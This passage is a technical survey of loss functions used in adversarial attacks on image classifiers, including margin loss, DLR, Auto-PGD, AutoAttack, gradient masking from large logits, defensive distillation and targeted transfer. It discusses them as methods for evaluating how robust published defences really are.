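The margin loss pushes the highest wrong logit up and the true logit down, each with weight 1, whatever the probabilities are. It puts no weight on the other logits. The loss is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) treats a tie, where the loss is zero, as an error. If an adversarial example exists within the limit, the input that maximizes the margin loss there is therefore adversarial. Maximizing cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this.

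Carlini and Wagner use a targeted version that minimises the highest other logit minus the target's logit. It replaces negative values with zero, so it stops pushing the target's logit above the others as soon as the target class leads. A parameter called kappa lets the attacker require a larger lead.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies the margin loss and its gradient by 10 without changing the direction. A sign step is then the same as before. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that an extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble in principle. They proposed an objective that doesn't depend on scale at all, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

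$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Doubling the logits gives −6/8, the same value. When the model classifies the input correctly, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

If fox's logit falls from 1 to 0, the denominator grows and the loss rises from −0.75 to −0.6, although the gap between cat and dog hasn't changed. An attacker using DLR therefore uses part of the change to the image to lower the third class's logit. Croce and Hein intended this kind of bias towards images where the top two classes are close and the third is well behind. The effect shrinks as the top two approach a tie, and DLR's gradient then points in the same direction as the margin loss's.

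A targeted attack needs a different denominator. If fox is the target and cat leads, then the numerator and the denominator are both cat's logit minus fox's, so the loss stays at −1 and gives no direction. Croce and Hein replace $z_{(3)}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The targeted form of DLR needs at least four classes, and the untargeted form needs at least three. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on vote-reading classifiers that have only two classes, marked and unmarked. The researchers got zero gradients with cross-entropy, so they used only the numerator of DLR, which is the margin loss.

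The probability margin replaces the logits in the margin loss with probabilities:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y$$

For the cat photograph, the probability margin $p_{\max} - p_y$ is −0.89, where "max" marks the highest-scoring wrong class. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that its gradient is the sum of the untargeted cross-entropy gradient, weighted by $p_y$, and the cross-entropy gradient targeted at the highest-scoring wrong class, weighted by $p_{\max}$. The margin loss's gradient is the same sum without the weights, because $\log p_{\max} - \log p_y = z_{\max} - z_y$.

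The table compares the pushes on the cat photograph. Each row is scaled so that the push on dog is 1, since a sign step ignores the overall size.

| Objective | Cat | Dog | Fox | The push fades when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1.37 | 1 | 0.37 | cat's probability nears 1 |
| Targeted cross-entropy (dog) | −0.98 | 1 | −0.02 | dog's probability nears 1 |
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 | never |
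| DLR | −0.25 | 1 | −0.75 | cat falls to third place |
| Probability margin | −1.17 | 1 | 0.17 | either probability nears 1 |

Each row sums to zero, so adding the same constant to every logit changes none of the objectives. Only DLR is also unchanged by rescaling the logits.

The probability margin's effect on the logits changes during an attack. It pushes the logit of each class i, other than the true class and the top wrong class, with weight $p_i(p_y - p_{\max})$. While the true class is well ahead, this raises the other wrong classes' logits too, as cross-entropy does. Near a tie the weight falls to zero, so the objective pushes only the top two logits.

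### Seven objectives on MNIST

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested how much the objective matters. To find the smallest change that produces a chosen class, they minimised the distance from the original image plus a constant c times the objective. They searched for c with 20 steps of binary search, running the Adam optimiser for 10,000 iterations at each value. The table gives their results for 1,000 MNIST attacks with randomly chosen target classes. In these runs they used a change of variables, which writes each pixel value as a function that always stays between 0 and 1.

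| Objective to minimise | Success rate | Mean L2 change when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Probability difference, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed probability difference | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Another logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Logit difference, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
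| Smoothed logit difference | 100% | 3.53 |

The probability difference has the smallest change, 3.22, but that figure covers only the 44% of attacks that worked, presumably the easier ones. Against the hardest target class for each image, its success rate fell to 18%, while the logit difference still succeeded every time. Other ways of keeping the pixels in range raised the probability difference's average-case success rate to 63% and 74%, but with much larger changes.

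Carlini and Wagner explain this by observing that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial example. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat at the start and steep near the boundary. The attacker needs an enormous c to move off the flat part, but that value is far too large on the steep part, where the distance term stops influencing the optimiser. The average c for the shortfall objective was about a million.

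They apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. The targeted cross-entropy gradient weights the target's logit by $1 - p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start of the attack. The argument fits the probability difference better, because both of its terms are flat while the model is confident in the true class, but they didn't discuss that case.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

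Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow, and most evaluations use projected gradient descent with a fixed limit on the perturbation size. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons projected gradient descent fails, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and changed both.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε, twice the limit on the change, and adds some momentum from the previous step. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. It also halves the step size if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change there. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

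Croce and Hein ran it on 43 models that other researchers had trained to resist L-infinity attacks. They compared it with six versions of ordinary projected gradient descent, and the table shows the version that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Objective | Average robust accuracy, ordinary version | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
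| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy changed the results by about 4 to 5 points, while the better step-size rule changed them by 1 to 2. The margin loss and DLR have similar averages, but the main argument for DLR is that on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made hardly any difference.

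No single attack was best on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four of them in AutoAttack. It runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with targeted DLR. It also runs a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if all of these attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 points.

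### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss can also mislead an attacker. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers cat's logit steeply and dog's logit slightly. The attacker brightens the pixel because cat's logit falls faster, so a tiny change in that direction shrinks the difference. But cat's logit may soon level off, while darkening the pixel could eventually have raised dog's logit far above cat's.

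Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, illustrate this with a single input that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2. There is an adversarial example at −2, but the margin gradient leads to +2, where the model is still right. The gradient of the wrong class's logit alone leads to −2. They call the gradients imbalanced when one of the margin's two terms dominates like this.

The margin decomposition attack targets the two terms of the margin loss separately before combining them. The first 20 of its 100 steps either raise the highest wrong logit or lower the true one, alternating between restarts. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin loss. Both stages start with a step size of 2ε, which gradually shrinks.

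Margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best of four other untargeted attacks on six of 17 published defences for CIFAR-10. The difference was largest relative to older attacks. The robust accuracy of a model trained with adversarial interpolation was 73.12% under an ordinary margin-loss attack, 52.87% under Auto-PGD with DLR, and 45.07% under margin decomposition. Even with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, ordinary projected gradient descent only reduced this model's accuracy to 70.70% on a set of 1,000 images.

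Ma and colleagues traced part of the imbalance to label smoothing, a training method that assigns some of the probability to the wrong classes. This encourages the network to give all the wrong classes similar logits, and the gradients of those logits become small. They trained the same network with and without it:

| Training | Robust accuracy, projected gradient descent | Robust accuracy, margin decomposition |
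|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seemed to add 6 to 11 points of robustness, but the stronger attack removed the entire gain. This is good evidence because only the training labels changed.

Trying several target classes also avoids much of the problem of imbalanced gradients. Targeted DLR alone reduced the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy to 37.53%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 36.46%, both well below its accuracy under the single margin decomposition attack. Ma and colleagues' own ensemble came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model. Imbalanced gradients are therefore mainly a danger for people who rely on one low-compute untargeted attack.

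### Why the probability margin did better in 2024

Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin on 29 of the most robust public models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On every model, it gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss, under both ordinary projected gradient descent and Auto-PGD. Its advantage over the best of the other three losses was mostly 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, but averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet under Auto-PGD.

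This doesn't contradict the 44% success rate on MNIST, because the attacks use the gradient differently. Carlini and Wagner weighed the objective against distance, so a tiny gradient left the image unchanged. Xie and colleagues fixed the distance limit in advance and used only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produced a full step. A gradient that rounded to zero could still defeat their attack, but this probably didn't happen often, because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones.

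Once the size of the gradient stops mattering, the outcome depends on the relative weights. Xie and colleagues argue that cross-entropy explores many wrong classes but has trouble concentrating on one, while the margin loss concentrates on one and ignores the rest. The probability margin shifts from exploring to concentrating as the top two classes get closer. The larger advantage on ImageNet fits this account, since ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, but it also differs from the other datasets in its images and models.

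Their complete attack combines the probability margin with the two stages of margin decomposition, which narrowed the differences between losses. The new loss lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.55 points compared with the original margin decomposition attack. The single attack matched or beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models in about 3% of the time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's result on all 29 models, in about a quarter of the time. For a user, the time saved matters more than the small gain in attack strength.

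The same experiments weaken the general case for DLR. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models, usually by less than a point, but DLR was stronger on all the CIFAR models. Croce and Hein's averages describe the defences of 2020, some of which had flaws that made cross-entropy fail, and the ranking doesn't hold for every robust model.

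### Implementation and the order of the losses

Published comparisons of attacks also depend on how the attacks are coded. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of passes through the model. It scored each implementation by how close it came, across every size of change, to the best result from all the attacks combined. A score of 100% means that the implementation always matched that best result.

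For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code. AdvLib uses DLR by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because the versions Cinà and colleagues compared differed in more than the loss. The two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet results of Xie and colleagues suggest that the loss usually has a much smaller effect. In another case, Cinà and colleagues traced a fall from 90.9% to 26% to a library that ran five restarts instead of one and used up its allowance of passes.

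Cross-entropy can still fail badly on particular models. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy couldn't bring one model's robust accuracy to zero even when it could set every pixel to any value. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the whole image, so the failure must lie in the attack. The researchers switched from cross-entropy to the plain logit difference.

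In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried a hybrid Auto-PGD that uses cross-entropy in a short initial phase and then DLR for the main run. A refined version adds a few steps that push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit. The table shows their results for two networks, with run times for the first.

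| Auto-PGD objective | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Time | Robust accuracy, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 37.43% |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 32.52% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s | 36.45% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 31.44% |
| The same, refined | 67.44% | 275 s | 31.40% |
| Targeted DLR, several classes | 67.29% | 1938 s | 31.28% |

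Starting with cross-entropy beat using DLR alone in all 12 settings tested. This may be because, far from the boundary, much of DLR's push goes into lowering the third-highest logit, while cross-entropy raises the logits of all the wrong classes. Near the boundary, DLR acts mainly on the top two logits. The probability margin makes a similar transition within a single formula. On what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network, Xie and colleagues' complete attack reached 67.33%, which differs from the refined hybrid's result by 11 images in 10,000.

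## Why large logits can make a weak model look robust

Suppose a developer multiplies every logit of the cat, dog and fox classifier by 100, so the cat photograph's logits become 500, 200 and 100. This changes none of the classifier's predictions, so every adversarial example still works. But projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, run in the default number format of most deep-learning software, won't change the photograph at all.

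The attack stops because the weights that cross-entropy puts on the logits, $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_i$ for each wrong class, all round to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero for every pixel. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist.

### Where rounding takes over

Single precision, the default format, uses 32 bits per number and keeps 24 significant binary digits. Softmax software usually subtracts the highest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, because a number like $e^{500}$ is too large to store. The top class then has an exponential of 1, and the runner-up has $e^{-D}$, where D is the logit gap.

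The next number above 1 in single precision is $1 + 2^{-23}$. With two classes, the sum $1 + e^{-D}$ rounds to 1 once $e^{-D}$ is at most half that step, or $2^{-24}$, which happens at D = 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.6. Rounding the exact probability instead would give 1 from D = 25 ln 2 ≈ 17.3, because numbers just below 1 are half as far apart as those just above it. Either way, a gap of about 17 makes the confidence exactly 1 and the true class's weight exactly 0.

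The wrong classes' probabilities last much longer, since the format can store very small numbers. The smallest positive one is $2^{-149}$, and anything below half of it becomes zero. The runner-up's probability therefore vanishes at D = 150 ln 2 ≈ 104. (Some hardware treats everything below $2^{-126}$ as zero, which lowers this limit to about 87.)

| Logits multiplied by | Logit gap | Computed confidence | Weight on cat | Weight on dog | Estimated distance to the boundary |
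|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.936 | −0.064 | 0.047 | 5/255 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5/255 |
| 100 | 300 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/255 |

At ten times the original scale, the attack still works but only raises dog's logit, because cat's weight is now zero. At a hundred times the scale, both weights are zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. The gradient can also vanish at gaps somewhat below 104, because backpropagation multiplies the tiny weights by the network's slopes and some of the products may round to zero.

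The limits depend on the number format. In standard 16-bit half precision they fall to about 8 and 17, and in 64-bit double precision they rise to about 37 and 745. Rerunning the attack in double precision would therefore let it make progress again on the photograph with a gap of 300.

Rounding can also make a gradient inaccurate before it reaches zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compare the worst rounding error with the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes. That part is weighted by $1 - p_{\text{top}}$, which shrinks as the gap grows, so its relative error rises. They assume a fixed worst-case error of $2^{-23}$ in single precision. This is about right for $p_y - 1$, a difference between two numbers close to 1, but pessimistic for the wrong classes' probabilities,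 which keep about seven accurate digits even when tiny.

To fix this, they divide the logits by the current gap, treated as a constant, and multiply by a chosen number t before computing cross-entropy. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, and the 2025 paper derives a value for t. With two classes, the weight to maximise is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$. Its peak, near t = 1.28, is less than 4% higher than its value at t = 1, so most of the benefit should come from dividing by the gap. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting attack was stronger than attacks using cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

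### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind, defensive distillation, multiplied its logits by accident. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature T before softmax.
2. Run this network on the training images and use its probabilities as new labels. An image of a seven might now have the label "80% seven, 20% one".
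3. Train a second network of the same design on the new labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

During training, the distilled network has to produce logits that still give confident predictions after division by the temperature T. The last step removes the division, so the logits that reach softmax are about T times too large. Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. In most cases, the distilled network's probabilities for the wrong classes rounded to zero.

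Distillation looked very effective at first. In the original MNIST tests, the success rate of a targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel then tried the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 on 10,000 digits. It succeeded on 88.03% against an undistilled network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

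Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by T before softmax and using the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. Distillation showed no sign of helping in this comparison, though they caution that it isn't entirely fair because they had designed the modifications for distilled networks.

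Their logit-based attacks, which avoid softmax, succeeded on 100% of images for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the correlation between the distillation temperature and the average L2 change needed was −0.05, so a higher temperature brought no extra protection. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 change needed to reach a random target class from 0.33 to 0.60. That is still only about a third of the L2 size of changing every pixel value by 8/255.

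A version of the few-pixel attack that takes its gradients from the logits also failed on distilled networks, so vanishing gradients don't explain every failure. Carlini and Wagner attribute this one to the attack treating all logit changes as equally important, even those that barely affect the probabilities, and suggest that larger logits magnify the problem. But the attack scores each pair of pixels by multiplying its effect on the target's logit by its effect on the other logits. Making all the logits T times larger multiplies every score by T², so the same pair still scores highest. The distilled network must therefore differ from the ordinary one in more than the scale of its logits.

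### The fast gradient puzzle

Dividing the logits by T should also have made the fast gradient sign method work against distillation. Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation remained effective even with the division, and that they couldn't explain why. They cite a note by Papernot and McDaniel, but it doesn't mention dividing the logits, and vanishing gradients alone would produce the success rates it reports. The result they couldn't explain therefore has no published figures to support it.

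In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) dispute the belief that only a sophisticated attack could defeat distillation. They trained a network to distinguish two MNIST digits and distilled it at T = 30, which made the logits about 15 times larger. The ordinary fast gradient sign method failed on most images, but the targeted version, which uses targeted cross-entropy, succeeded.

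They attribute the difference to the weight on the target's logit, which stays close to 1 while the target's predicted probability is near zero. Their formula also gives the true class's logit full weight, pushing it down, although they state that this weight fades to zero. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted gradients point in the same direction, so the untargeted attack failed only because its weights were too small.

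Katzir and Elovici nevertheless conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks, but this holds only for attacks that compute untargeted cross-entropy in the usual way. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can run the targeted attack on each wrong class in turn, or use the margin loss.

Carlini and Wagner define the fast gradient sign method with a target class, yet they report gradients of zero. The software may be the reason. If a program computes the target's probability first and then takes the logarithm, a probability that has rounded to zero leaves no usable gradient. This doesn't happen if the program computes the log-probability directly from the logits, because the target's weight in the gradient stays near 1.

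Katzir and Elovici also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, since training relies on the same strong gradient as the attacks. This doesn't follow, because the loss gradient gives the direction in which to push the logits, but robustness depends on how far a small change to the pixels can move them.

### Rescaling a published model

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of scale on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to produce a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. Since division doesn't change the model's predictions, the original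 estimate had overstated its robustness.

They also ran other attacks on this model, using the full test set and an L-infinity limit of 0.031:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 79.67% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 47.99% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 41.16% |
| FAB | 40.73% |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% |

Testing with the standard attack, which uses cross-entropy loss, overestimated the model's robust accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had not been badly misled, but anyone who tested the model only with the standard attack could have been.

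FAB avoids this problem because it uses gradients of logit differences. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the attack and proves that its output doesn't change if all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number or the same constant is added to each.

### Shrinking and matching the logits

Very small logits cause a different problem. Dividing the original cat, dog and fox logits by 100 gives 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the probabilities become 0.341, 0.331 and 0.328. The cross-entropy gradient is now large, but it pushes dog and fox up almost equally. With a thousand classes, it would spread the push over 999 wrong classes, and little of it would reach the one nearest the boundary. An attacker can correct this by scaling up the logits, which concentrates the push on the runner-up.

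*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed defences that constrain the logits during training. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and an attacked copy. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of different clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Adversarial logit pairing is appealing because an attack that can't move the logits can't reverse the gap. But the training only matches the logits for the attacked copies it generates, so other changes within the same limit may still move them.

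Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under projected gradient descent from 1.5% to 27.9%. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the accuracy of a model trained this way to 0.6% under the threat model the defence was meant for (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*).

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made adversarial examples harder to find by gradient but provided no real robustness. Adversarial logit pairing seemed to help, especially when combined with adversarial training, though much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. The results depended heavily on the settings of projected gradient descent, such as its step size.

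### Temperature as a defence in 2025 and 2026

Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a classifier at a high temperature and used it at temperature 1, without training a second network. They found that this matched full defensive distillation. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then tested and attacked them at temperature 1. The table gives these classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of projected gradient descent and under a Carlini and Wagner attack, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

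| Network | Training temperature | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Carlini and Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| ResNet50 | 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| ResNet50 | 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |
| Vision Transformer | 1 | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| Vision Transformer | 10 | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |

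Xuan and colleagues interpret the results in the projected gradient descent column as a gain in robustness. They argue that generating the attacks at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. But if the network was trained at a high temperature, temperature 1 probably weakens the gradients, because softmax then receives the enlarged logits without their being scaled down.

The reported figures suggest gradient masking. The ResNet50's accuracy under projected gradient descent rises from 0.56% at a temperature of 10 to 91.09% at 30, as it would if the gaps had passed a rounding limit. At a temperature of 10, the Vision Transformer's accuracy rises by 89 points under projected gradient descent but only 0.2 under the Carlini and Wagner attack. A model's robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under the strongest attack tried, so the ResNet50 trained at a temperature of 100 has at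 most 37.32%, its accuracy under Carlini and Wagner. Even that may be too high, since at a temperature of 1 the same attack left the model with 19.19% accuracy, while projected gradient descent reduced it to zero. The ResNet50 may have gained some real robustness, but showing this would require running the attacks with the logits divided by the training temperature.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying all the logits by a random positive number m to defend against black-box attackers who rely on the model's scores. The gap that an attacker calculates then fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the image. The cat photograph's gap of 3 appears as 1.5 when m = 0.5 and as 6 when m = 2.

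However, random scaling doesn't change the ratios of logit differences. The gap between cat and dog is 0.75 times the gap between cat and fox for any value of m. An attacker who receives accurate probabilities for at least three classes could therefore compute the DLR loss from them and ignore the scaling.

### Checks for masking

The quickest check is to rescale the logits. An evaluator can count the zeros in the gradient, then repeat the cross-entropy attack with the logits multiplied by several factors above and below 1. Rescaling doesn't change the model's decisions, so if robust accuracy falls, the earlier figure was too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used a scaling factor of 10 against a defence that weights training images by how close they are to a boundary, and found a considerable drop in robust accuracy. A single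 factor may not suit every image, because gaps differ. Yu and colleagues avoid choosing one by dividing each image's logits by that image's own gap.

With a scale-invariant loss such as DLR, an attacker doesn't need to search for a factor to rescale the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, one 2020 defence for CIFAR-10 had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 0.00% with targeted DLR.

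Scale invariance doesn't help if the gradients are misleading for another reason. Another 2020 defence makes the network's output jump as the pixels change, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output a short step away. Targeted DLR reduced the defence's accuracy from 79.28% to 32.34%, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which searches at random, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

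A gradient-free attack should normally be weaker than one that uses gradients, so its doing better is a strong sign of gradient masking. Its failure is much weaker evidence that a model is robust. A third defence kept 71.43% accuracy against the gradient-free Square Attack but only 2.06% against the gradient-based Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

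## Pushing the gap further: confident errors and transfer to other models

An attacker can keep altering the image after the prediction changes. This can widen the gap between the target class's logit and the others, making the model more confident in its mistake. A wider gap also makes the image more likely to fool other models, which helps an attacker who can't inspect the model they want to fool.

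### A required lead

Carlini and Wagner control the lead with a number called kappa, written κ. For a target class t, their objective is

$$f = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

With κ = 0, f is the same logit difference, cut off at zero, as in the MNIST comparison. With κ = 10, f keeps falling until the target class's logit leads the highest other logit by 10. After that f is constant, so further optimization only brings the image closer to the original. In practice, the final lead is therefore close to κ.

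The limits on confidence from the logit gap apply here with D = κ:

| κ | Highest confidence | Lowest, 10 classes | Lowest, 1000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.957 |
| 20 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With ten classes, a display with three decimal places would show 1.000 for every κ from 10 upwards.

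### Transfer to a second model

An adversarial example transfers if it was made on one model, the source, and also fools another. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, attacked the first with κ between 0 and 40, and tested the resulting examples on the second. The share that transferred rose linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%.

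A simple model explains why the lead matters. Suppose that, for the altered cat photograph, the second network's dog logit minus its cat logit is 6 lower than the first network's. If dog leads by 1 on the first network, cat still leads by 5 on the second. If dog leads by 10 on the first, it leads by 4 on the second. The disagreement between two networks varies from image to image, so a larger lead is enough for more of the images. (A larger lead usually also takes a larger change to the image, and this attack has no fixed limit on the change, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.)

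Defensively distilling the second network at a temperature of 100 made transfer harder, but the transfer rate still reached 100% at κ = 40. The attacker doesn't need the distilled network's gradients, so masking them doesn't prevent the attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence make high-confidence examples on an undefended model and show that they fail to transfer to the defended one.

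The source model's confidence is a poor predictor of transfer. On the ordinary network, about half of the rise in transfer came above κ = 10, where that confidence was already at least 0.9996. On the distilled network, transfer was still rising at logit gaps so large that single precision rounds the source model's confidence to exactly 1.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

Targeted transfer is much harder on ImageNet, because the second model has to predict the same wrong class out of a thousand. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that earlier researchers had made it look even harder by stopping their attacks too soon, typically after 20 iterations or fewer. Untargeted attacks reach their best transfer rate quickly, but targeted ones need far more iterations.

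Extra iterations also help only if the loss keeps widening the gap. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) attacked 50 images on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and measured the average gap between the target's logit and the 20 highest other logits. With cross-entropy, the gap grew rapidly at first and then levelled off at about 10. Further iterations lowered the target's logit and the other logits together.

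Zhao and colleagues proposed dropping softmax and maximising the target's logit directly:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

With this loss, the gradient on the target's logit stays constant, whereas under cross-entropy it shrinks. The target logit's lead kept growing throughout the 300 iterations that Weng and colleagues ran with this loss.

In two versions of their attack, Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits, which they call logit calibration. The first divides the logits by a temperature T during the attack. At T = 5, a lead of 10 becomes a lead of 2, so by their reasoning the attack should not stall until the lead reaches about 50. The second divides the logits by the current gap between the top two, which keeps the target's probability below $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. A third version replaces cross-entropy with the angle between the target class's weights and the values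 that enter the last layer.

The table shows how often the second network predicted the target class. The attacks used a ResNet-50 to perturb 1,000 images, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. All used momentum, random resizing and other standard techniques for improving transfer.

| Loss | DenseNet-121, 20 iterations | DenseNet-121, 300 iterations | VGG-16, 300 iterations | Inception-v3, 300 iterations |
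|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 42.7% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 12.2% |
| Cross-entropy, divided by the gap | 33.3% | 76.5% | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| T = 5 combined with the angle | 34.5% | 82.4% | 72.2% | 13.1% |

On DenseNet-121, the first four losses differ by about 6 points after 20 iterations, but after 300 iterations cross-entropy is about 30 points behind the others, which fits the stalled lead.

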